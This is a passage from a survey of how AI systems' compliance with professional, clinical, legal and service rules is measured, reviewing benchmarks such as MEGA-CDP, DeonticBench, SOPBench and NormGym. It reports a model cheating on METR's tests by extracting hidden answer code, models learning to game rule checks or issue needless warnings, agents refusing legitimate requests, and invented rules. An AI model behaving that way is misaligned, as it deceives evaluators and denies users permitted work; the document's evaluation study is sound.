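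Graders also tend to disagree about borderline answers. Rhodes and Singer had three language models judge the same stored answers, and one system's score differed by as much as 0.22 between judges on a 0-to-1 scale. The judges still ranked the systems in the same order, except for two whose scores were 0.02 apart. Graded scores may therefore be safer for comparing systems than for deciding whether a system is good enough.

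Measured quantities bring another difficulty. Suppose N1 and N2 each allow 24 hours for a notice. The system writes to the engineer after 4 hours, 20 hours early, and to the building department after 34 hours, 10 hours late. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, define two ways of adding up such margins, where φ is the margin on each norm (negative for a violation) and α is the norm's weight:

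- Overall score: the sum of α × φ
- Violations only: the sum of α × max(0, −φ)

With equal weights, the overall score is 20 − 10 = +10, which looks acceptable because promptness towards the engineer offsets the late notice to the department. The second formula gives 10, the size of the breach. Only the second is suitable for judging conduct, because being early with one duty doesn't excuse being late with another. Averages can also hide a breach. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car breaks one rule by 100 and barely satisfies another, by 0.1, so its average score is about −50.

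Grouping violations into bands makes the numbers more sensible. Halder and colleagues suggest treating speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h as equivalent, and speeding by 10 km/h as much worse. But someone has to choose the thresholds between bands. For most norms, the evaluator would do better to keep the yes-or-no verdict and report the degree separately, for example by noting that half of the late notices were less than three hours late.

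### Rule-keeping and task success

A system's completion rate and compliance rate are not enough to work out how often it completes a task while following the rules, because it can do either without the other. A system that completes 80% of its tasks and complies with the rules in 80% may have done both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of them. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which describes a method for making web agents safer, therefore reports completion, compliance and their overlap separately.

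How often successful runs also follow the rules depends on the tasks. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), 71 of 570 successful runs on one set of tasks contained a violation, or about one in eight. In one batch of runs on airline tasks, only 1 of 152 successful runs did. The airline benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change often makes the task fail too. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that up to 15% of successful runs contained a violation in other runs of airline tasks, but nobody checked that figure against human judgements.

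How evaluators treat rule-breaking runs can greatly change a measure of ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried in June to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

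| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows use the same data. The confidence interval in the first row does not include the estimates in the other two because it covers chance variation but not the choice of scoring rule. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it is not a neutral choice. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

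Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what a system can achieve within the rules. But the resulting score can't distinguish a weak system that follows the rules from a strong one that often cheats. Anyone choosing an engineering assistant would want to know the difference, so the violation rate needs to be reported separately. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so that rate reflects the test set-up as well as the model.

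### Checking what the score means

Wang and colleagues stress that validity is a property of a particular use of a score, not of the test itself. A violation rate of 20% on N1 might be good evidence that one reviewer is worse than another but poor evidence of whether either could work unsupervised. They compared 18 language models on three safety benchmarks and found that each benchmark ranked the models differently. When they had tested only seven models, two of the benchmarks had seemed negatively correlated (−0.64), but with all 18 the correlation was +0.02. A good score on engineering norms may therefore be weak evidence of how a system would treat a lawyer's duties.

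The most direct check is to have practising engineers judge some of the same runs. They should not see the decision model's verdicts, the name of the system or what happened afterwards. Unlike the panel that tested the rules, these engineers read whole traces, so they can also catch misread facts. The sample should include runs that the model passed, so that the engineers can find violations it missed. They could also be asked which of two systems they would rather have on their own project, to see whether their preferences match the scores.

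People who judge conformity may agree only modestly. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), people who judged whether customer-service agents had followed company policy agreed with each other in only 65% to 74% of cases. The automatic evaluators matched the human labels no better than a program that always answered "compliant" would have. The human labels converged only after the researchers told people to judge the outcome alone. The paper recommends turning each clause of a policy into a condition that a program can check against single events, and keeping the parts that need interpretation separate. A decision model does something similar, but the paper does not test whether this approach would improve agreement.

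Because clinical guidelines are usually advisory, justified departures should be scored separately from unjustified ones. Suppose a guideline's recommendation applies in 50 runs and the system departs from it in 10. The overall departure rate is 20%, but if doctors find that 6 of the departures were justified, the rate of unjustified departures is 8%. The doctors should consider only reasons that the system recorded when it acted, because a language model can easily write a plausible excuse afterwards.

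The doctors also need to look at a sample of the 40 runs where the system followed the guideline. In some of them, it may have recommended a drug that had made the patient seriously ill the year before. Those runs would count as successes in a conformity score. The test should therefore include cases where a competent doctor would depart from the guideline, and a system that follows the guideline in all of those cases has done badly.

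Some apparent violations come from errors in the encoding. Rhodes and Singer had a language model extract rules from policies, and an expert found that 94.6% of the rules he checked were faithful to the text. But the extracted rules tended to omit qualifications, such as an exception at the end of a sentence. The models therefore had to meet stricter rules than the policies contained, which made the measured violation rate too high.

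A score also reflects conformity only to the norms that the test cases press the system to break. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) measures this coverage by counting the parts of a policy that at least one task would require the agent to break. For example, a request to remove a passenger from a booking tests a rule that forbids it. Almost any test would look complete if every rule that was merely relevant to a task counted. If no client in the balcony scenarios asks the system to keep quiet, a perfect score is little evidence of whether it would warn the engineer under pressure.

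A high score may also mean that the system has learned to pass the test. Developers can use a decision model's verdicts as a training signal, as *Policy-Verified Self-Training* does. This may improve conduct, but the system can also learn whatever satisfies the rules as written. If N1 requires a message that names the balcony, the weak supports and the risk to people, a system could learn to send such a message about every drawing. It would never violate N1, but the engineer in charge would soon stop reading its messages. The over-restriction rate might reveal this if it counted needless warnings.

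Evaluators can look for several signs:

- The system does worse on new scenarios, written after its training ended, than on published ones of similar difficulty.
- It keeps a rule under one wording and breaks it under another. Rhodes and Singer propose restating each rule three times to detect this, but they have not yet measured it.
- It does worse under pressure. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.21 when the prompts became adversarial, while the scores of two Claude models hardly changed.
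- Its working notes discuss the evaluation. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment.

None of these is conclusive. A system may violate norms under pressure even if it was never exposed to the test, and with 50 runs in each set, a difference between violation rates of 20% and 30% could easily be due to chance. A better safeguard is to have someone else encode the same norms separately, keep that version away from the developers, and use it only for the final evaluation.

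### The objection that conformity is not competence

An engineer could object that none of this measures how well a reviewer finds defects, which matters most. A reviewer might report every overruled warning, keep every secret and preserve every calculation, yet miss half of the weak balconies. An employer would probably prefer to supervise a reviewer who finds all of them but handles clients badly.

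The evidence gives the objection some support. On OpenAI's specification, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.81, while the larger GPT-4o scored 0.67. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between safety scores and success at customer-service tasks after allowing for the models' general knowledge, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The best reply is to accept the distinction between competence and conduct, as the professions do. Engineers pass examinations to show that they know their subject, and licensing boards consider complaints about their conduct. Even a brilliant engineer breaks the Code by hiding a danger from the public. Similarly, a conformity score can give a reason not to trust a system, however capable it is, but it can't establish that the system is good at its job.

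The two also overlap more than the objection suggests, because following many norms takes skill. The balcony runs start just after the warning, so they leave out the hardest part of the work. If they started with the drawings instead, the system would have to find the weak supports before it could warn anyone. The evaluator could plant faults of known severity in some of the drawings, have engineers review the same set, and publish the shares of faults found by the system and by the engineers alongside the violation rate.

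## What rule-based tests have found about language models

The balcony case needs an encoder, a panel of engineers and somebody to read the traces. The largest tests of language models avoid most of that work by using rules that are already close to algorithms, such as clinical guidelines, tax law and customer-service procedures, and often by having language models write the cases and mark the answers. Some of these tests measure whether a model can apply rules to another person's case, and others measure whether it follows rules in its own work.

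### Right answers and right steps in medicine

A doctor can choose the right treatment after skipping a test that happened not to matter for that patient. To detect this in language models, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, built MEGA-CDP, one of the benchmarks used to test MedDEx. They collected 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese and had GPT-5.2 turn each one into a tree of yes-or-no questions. Each of the 42,353 routes from root to leaf became a reference path, with a median of six questions per path, and GPT-5.2 invented a patient for each. Chen and colleagues then tested 16 models on 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines.

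Each model took two tests. In the first, it received the guideline and a description of the patient, and wrote its reasoning as numbered steps followed by a conclusion. In the second, it received the guideline but had to question a simulated patient, who answered only yes or no. The questions it asked counted as its path.

To score a path, GPT-5.4 Mini rates every pairing of a reference step with a model's step from 1 to 5, according to how far the two express the same decision. Chen and colleagues average five such ratings, rescale the result to between 0 and 1, and subtract it from 1 to get a cost. Dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences of different lengths, then matches up the steps. Every step needs at least one partner, the order may not run backwards, and the method chooses the alignment with the lowest total cost. The path cost is the average over the matched pairs:

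path cost = total cost of the pairs / number of pairs

The tree for N1 gives a three-step example. The path to "violated" is that the client overruled the warning, people were in danger, and the system did not notify the engineer in time. Suppose a model states the first and third steps but omits the danger, and that two steps cost 0 if they match and 1 if they don't:

| Reference step | Model's step 1: overruled | Model's step 2: not notified |
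|---|---|---|
| Overruled | 0 | 1 |
| In danger | 1 | 1 |
| Not notified | 1 | 0 |

The first and last reference steps have exact partners. The danger must share one of those partners, at a cost of 1, so the path cost is (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 33%.

The score has two oddities. It does not penalise repetition, so a model that stated the first step three times before moving on to the last would lower its path cost to 25% or less. And if a model gave all three steps but swapped the first two, the lowest total cost would be 2, which some alignments reach with three pairs and others with four. The path cost could then be 67% or 50%, because the formula does not specify which alignment to use. Exact ties like this are probably less common with averaged ratings.

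The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Path cost, full description | Right conclusion | Path cost, dialogue | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.41% | 63.06% | 67.43% | 23.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.42% | 75.38% | 55.92% | 45.40% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (medical) | 33.87% | 67.72% | 70.28% | 16.61% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.23% | 75.81% | 63.66% | 26.64% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 42.35% | 66.69% | 68.27% | 35.10% |
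| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.61% | 65.14% | 65.32% | 28.73% |

With the full description, GPT-5.4 followed the reference paths most closely but ranked eleventh of 16 for correct conclusions. Qwen3-235B reached the most correct conclusions but ranked ninth for its paths. A nearly perfect path can end at the wrong conclusion, because a mistake at the last of six questions may add only about 17% to the path cost. Hospitals that want to review a model's reasoning would therefore choose a different model from hospitals that only want the right treatment.

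A high path cost doesn't always mean bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to split criteria that a guideline requires together into a sequence of separate questions. If a guideline requires both a fever and a rash, the tree has to put one before the other, and a model that checks them in the opposite order loses marks even though the guideline doesn't set an order. This probably affects individual cases more than the ranking. An alternative score that gives order much less weight produced the same top five models, ranked the same way.

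OpenAI's models built the trees, created the patients and rated the steps, so GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage. It kept its lead when Chen and colleagues replaced the judge with Qwen3-8B, and again with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. But the reference steps stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 may have kept its lead because it phrases its reasoning much as GPT-5.2 does. In the dialogues, where the models wrote short questions instead of reasoning, it came tenth. The path cost also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4's was 18% with Qwen3-8B and 63% with BERTScore, so the figures are useful for ranking models but mean little on their own.

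For each of 200 pairs of paths, two people chose the one closer to the reference. The path cost matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as they matched each other's. This supports the comparison method but doesn't show that the reference paths are correct. Chen and colleagues checked those paths by sampling 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and 1% of the cases, though a language model did part of the checking. In a much smaller study by Deng and colleagues, people checked every machine-written tree and found errors.

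The average share of right conclusions fell from 65% with the full description to 25% in the dialogues. Having to ask for information clearly makes the task harder, but the set-up exaggerates the difference. GPT-5.4 completed only 75% of its dialogues in the required format, compared with 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simulated patient also makes up a plausible answer whenever the case description doesn't contain one, so a sensible question that isn't on the reference path can lead the model to a conclusion that differs from the answer key.

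Extra reasoning and medical training didn't reliably help. The "thinking" versions of two Qwen models reached about as many right conclusions as the ordinary versions, but had path costs of about 50%, compared with 34% and 37%. Baichuan-M3, which its developers trained from Qwen3-235B for clinical decisions, had slightly worse paths than the original in the first test. In the dialogues, its paths were clearly worse, but it reached more right conclusions. Having a program execute the rules seems to help much more. Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion in 61% of cases by itself and in 96% as part of MedDEx, though the set-ups were somewhat different.

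### Following guidelines from memory

MEGA-CDP gives the model the guideline, but a patient who asks a chatbot for advice is unlikely to supply one, so the chatbot has to know the recommendation and apply it unprompted. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested this with CPGBench. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, published from 2015 to August 2025 in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. A language model then wrote a conversation based on each recommendation.

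Each conversation serves two tests. In the detection test, the conversation already applies the recommendation, and the model has to identify it and give the guideline's title. In the adherence test, Tan and colleagues remove the correct response, and the model has to continue the conversation. A language model marks both. They tested eight models, including these four:

| Model | Identified the recommendation | Gave the guideline's title | Followed the recommendation |
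|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B identified the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many. A test of knowledge alone would have given them the same score. The low scores for guideline titles make the advice harder to check, because a doctor can't look up a guideline if the model can't name it.

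Fifty-six clinicians checked samples of the work and judged over 99% of the conversations suitable. Their agreement with the marking model ranged from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the task. That is high enough to compare averages over thousands of conversations, but at the lower end many individual marks will be wrong.

The score also can't show whether a model gives the same advice to patients who shouldn't receive it, because the recommendation applies in every conversation. A model that recommended screening to everyone would do well on all the screening guidelines. Canada, Britain and Germany supplied 63% of the recommendations, so a model that follows American advice could fail a conversation based on a Canadian guideline unless the text makes clear where the patient lives. The newest of the eight models dates from August 2025, so the percentages probably understate what current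 models can do.

Two smaller tests cover cancer. MedGUIDE, the multiple-choice test that Lu and colleagues used, has 7,747 questions based on 55 decision trees for 17 types of cancer, according to Tan and colleagues. The answer options show the model which treatments to consider. CancerGUIDE, from 2025, uses 121 lung cancer patients, and oncologists marked each patient's path through the guideline by hand. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy than machine-written ones, but also explains why there are so few.

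### Tax, baggage, housing and immigration rules

Law has an advantage over medicine for this kind of test, because many legal questions have a definite answer that a program can check. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, put together 6,232 tasks, each with the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question:

| Area | Tasks | Hard tasks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax owed | 100 | 35 | Amount in dollars |
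| Claims about federal tax | 276 | 30 | True or false |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | Amount in dollars |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | Yes or no |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | Accepted or dismissed |

The first four sets adapt earlier collections, and the appeals are new. Because the published decisions reveal the outcome, Dou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one as a statement of facts only, and people then revised these statements.

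Every task comes with a reference program in Prolog, mostly written by a language model. Dou and colleagues kept a program if it ran without errors and produced the known answer, and experts checked a sample. This filter works well for tax bills, since a faulty program will rarely produce the right amount. It works much less well for yes-or-no questions, where a program that applies the wrong rule still has about an even chance of passing. An encoder reusing the housing programs should therefore read them first.

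The published scores cover only the hard tasks. According to the abstract, the best results were 44.4% on tax owed and 46.6 on housing, but the paper's tables contain slightly higher scores: 45.8% on tax from GPT-5.2-Codex and 46.8 on housing from GPT-5.1. The housing score is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", multiplied by 100. Because there were only 35 tax tasks, the 95% interval around 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%.

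These scores come from tasks chosen to be hard, so they don't mean that language models get most tax questions wrong. Dou and colleagues ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice each on the whole benchmark and considered only tasks on which at least one of the six attempts failed. People then removed unclear cases. The low scores for those three models are partly a result of this selection.

On the housing tasks, GPT-5.2 scored a macro-F1 of 17.4 when it answered directly, without writing a program, and none of the eight main models scored above 33. Tossing a coin would give 40 to 50 on most mixes of yes and no answers. A model that doesn't know the law should do about as well as the coin, so scores this low suggest that the models misread the questions in the same way, or that some of the reference answers are wrong. Choosing tasks that models failed would tend to pick out those with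 wrong reference answers, though the human review should have removed some. The hard housing tasks also come with about a quarter as much statute text as the full set, so some may lack a provision that the answer depends on.

Writing a program helped in some areas and hurt in others:

| Model | Baggage fees, direct answer | Baggage fees, program with examples | Tax claims, direct answer | Tax claims, program with examples |
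|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.8% | 90.8% | 59.5 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 85.8% | 70.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 54.0 | 28.7 |

The large gains on baggage fees came mainly from the examples in the prompt. Without them, programs written by o3 were right 18.5% of the time and programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 5.7% of the time, both less accurate than answering directly. The airline's rules are the same for every passenger, so an example program for one passenger already contains much of what is needed for the next. This supports the usual practice of encoding a set of norms once and checking it thoroughly, instead of having a model encode them again for each case. The losses on tax claims are harder to interpret because Dou and colleagues chose the hard tasks by looking for failed programs, which puts programs at a disadvantage.

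Programs fail more visibly than direct answers because a faulty program often doesn't run, while a direct answer nearly always looks usable. An evaluator could treat a crash as "undetermined" and send the case to a person.

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing, over 90% came from applying the wrong rule. In baggage fees, at least 75% were arithmetic or threshold errors. For tax owed, the most common error was encoding a fact wrongly, such as the taxpayer's filing status. Better fact extraction would therefore help with tax bills but do little for housing.

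### Letting the model look up the statute

All those tasks put the full text of the rules in the prompt. Lawyers look up the sections they need, and a follow-up from June, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, tested whether models do better that way. The statute is a file, and the model can search it, read parts of it and run calculations in Python before it answers. The researchers used the hard tasks again, without housing. The table gives the share of tax bills that each model got right, using the more elaborate of the two main sets of search tools:

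| Model | Statute in the prompt | Statute looked up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that looking up the law helps frontier models and harms open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Their results don't fully support this. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, had the highest score, and Kimi K2, also open-weight, improved from 8% to 23%. On the tax tasks, size or general ability seems to explain the results better. On baggage fees, however, every open-weight model, including the largest, scored 5% or less with the lookup tools.

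Some of those failures may be due to slowness. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, and a timeout counted as a wrong answer. With these tools, the open-weight models timed out in about a quarter of their attempts, compared with under 2% for the others. It is also hard to tell which tools produced the gains, because the models got Python and the search tools at the same time, and a calculator alone might make tax calculations more accurate.

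A bigger problem is that the two papers report different baseline scores for the same model. With the statute in the prompt, GPT-5.1 got 16% of the tax bills right in the first paper and 54% in the second, and its score on baggage fees was 28% in one and 86% in the other. The 38-point gap in the tax results is more than twice the 15 points that GPT-5.1 gained from looking up the law. Dou and colleagues don't explain the gap, and until someone does, comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them.

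Both papers test whether a model can work out what the rules imply for someone else (a taxpayer, a tenant or an airline passenger). They don't test the model's own conduct, so a good score doesn't show that the model would follow the rules itself.

### Service procedures

SOPBench tests conduct by having an AI agent handle requests at a bank, a motor vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider or an online shop, where it must follow the procedure for each action. The results here come from its first version, AgentOrca, in which Li and colleagues set 663 tasks. An agent passes a task only if it makes every required check before acting, takes no forbidden action and leaves the database in the right state.

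The conditions for an action can be alternatives, or they may have to be checked in order. For example, users can prove their identity with either a password or a social security number. To renew insurance, the agent has to confirm that the user has a registered vehicle before it checks whether the vehicle is insured.

In early 2025, the pass rates included:

| Model | All five areas | Healthcare only |
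|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.6% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.1% | 25.4% |
| o1 | Not tested | 91.5% |

These models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. Even then, o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than the others in the one area where Li and colleagues could afford to run it. Scores fell when users tried to talk the agent out of its procedure, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare dropped to about 25%.

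A failed task isn't necessarily a violation. An agent that refuses a legitimate booking fails because the database ends up in the wrong state, and one that books correctly without checking anything fails because it skipped required steps. Evaluators would treat both very differently from booking a driving test for a child, so reporting the three results separately is more useful than combining them into one pass rate. Such figures can differ widely, as Banerjee and colleagues found in their more recent customer-management tests.

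### Rules that nobody has written down

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn rules by watching others and being corrected, as new employees must with some workplace rules. Six to ten characters act under a hidden rule in a simple grid that represents a place such as a café or a clothing shop. The researchers made up 50 arbitrary rules so that a model couldn't know them from its training. One forbids leaving by the left door, and another allows movement only on even-numbered turns.

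The model controls a newcomer for 200 steps. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see, and the model keeps a written guess at what the rule is. It then has to complete new tasks using its final guess. An attempt counts as a joint success if the newcomer finishes the task without breaking the rule:

| Participant | Finished the task | Finished without breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
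| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| People (best performance on each of 25 rules) | 100% | 88.0% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures happened because it hadn't worked out the rule, and it usually obeyed rules it knew. That is fairly encouraging for professional norms, which are mostly written down, but less so for a firm's unwritten habits. The human figure only shows that the tasks are possible. It uses the best human performance on each rule, so an average person would do worse.

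Models sometimes settle on a rule that doesn't exist. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty, yet the model kept its guess from step 40 to step 96 and changed it only after receiving a penalty itself. Overall, models likewise improved their guesses most after violating a rule themselves and hardly at all after watching others behave correctly. Most human participants said they had relied at least partly on watching others.

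That run is a single example, so it doesn't show how often models invent rules. There is some evidence that models don't just copy what they see. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules.

Invented rules would matter at work whether or not they led to a violation. If a balcony reviewer wrongly concluded that it must not write to the engineer in charge after office hours, it would break N1 whenever a client overruled it in the evening and it went on to another drawing. If it wrongly concluded that every drawing needed the client's approval, it would delay the project without breaking any norm on the list. That error would show up only in an over-restriction rate.

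Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. Its joint success rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. The grid is much simpler than a workplace, where rules change, colleagues disagree about them, and nobody visibly marks mistakes.

### What each study measured

| Test | Rules | What the model had to do | What the score measured | The model's own conduct? |
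|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP | Clinical guidelines, supplied | Reason about or question an invented patient | Match with the reference steps, and right conclusions | Partly, through the questions it asked |
| CPGBench | Clinical guidelines, from memory | Identify a recommendation and continue a conversation | Recommendations identified, named and followed | Yes, the advice it gave |
| MedGUIDE | Decision trees for cancer | Choose from a list of options | Right answers | No |
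| CancerGUIDE | A lung cancer guideline | Find a patient's path through the guideline | Agreement with oncologists | No |
| DeonticBench | Statutes and airline rules, supplied | Answer directly or write a program | Right amounts, and F1 on yes-or-no questions | No |
| DAR | The same rules without housing, in a searchable file | Look up the rules and answer | As DeonticBench | No |
| SOPBench (first version) | Service procedures, supplied | Carry out or refuse a user's request | Permitted actions, final database and required checks, all together | Yes |
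| NormGym | Arbitrary rules, hidden | Work out the rule and finish a task | Tasks finished without a violation | Yes |
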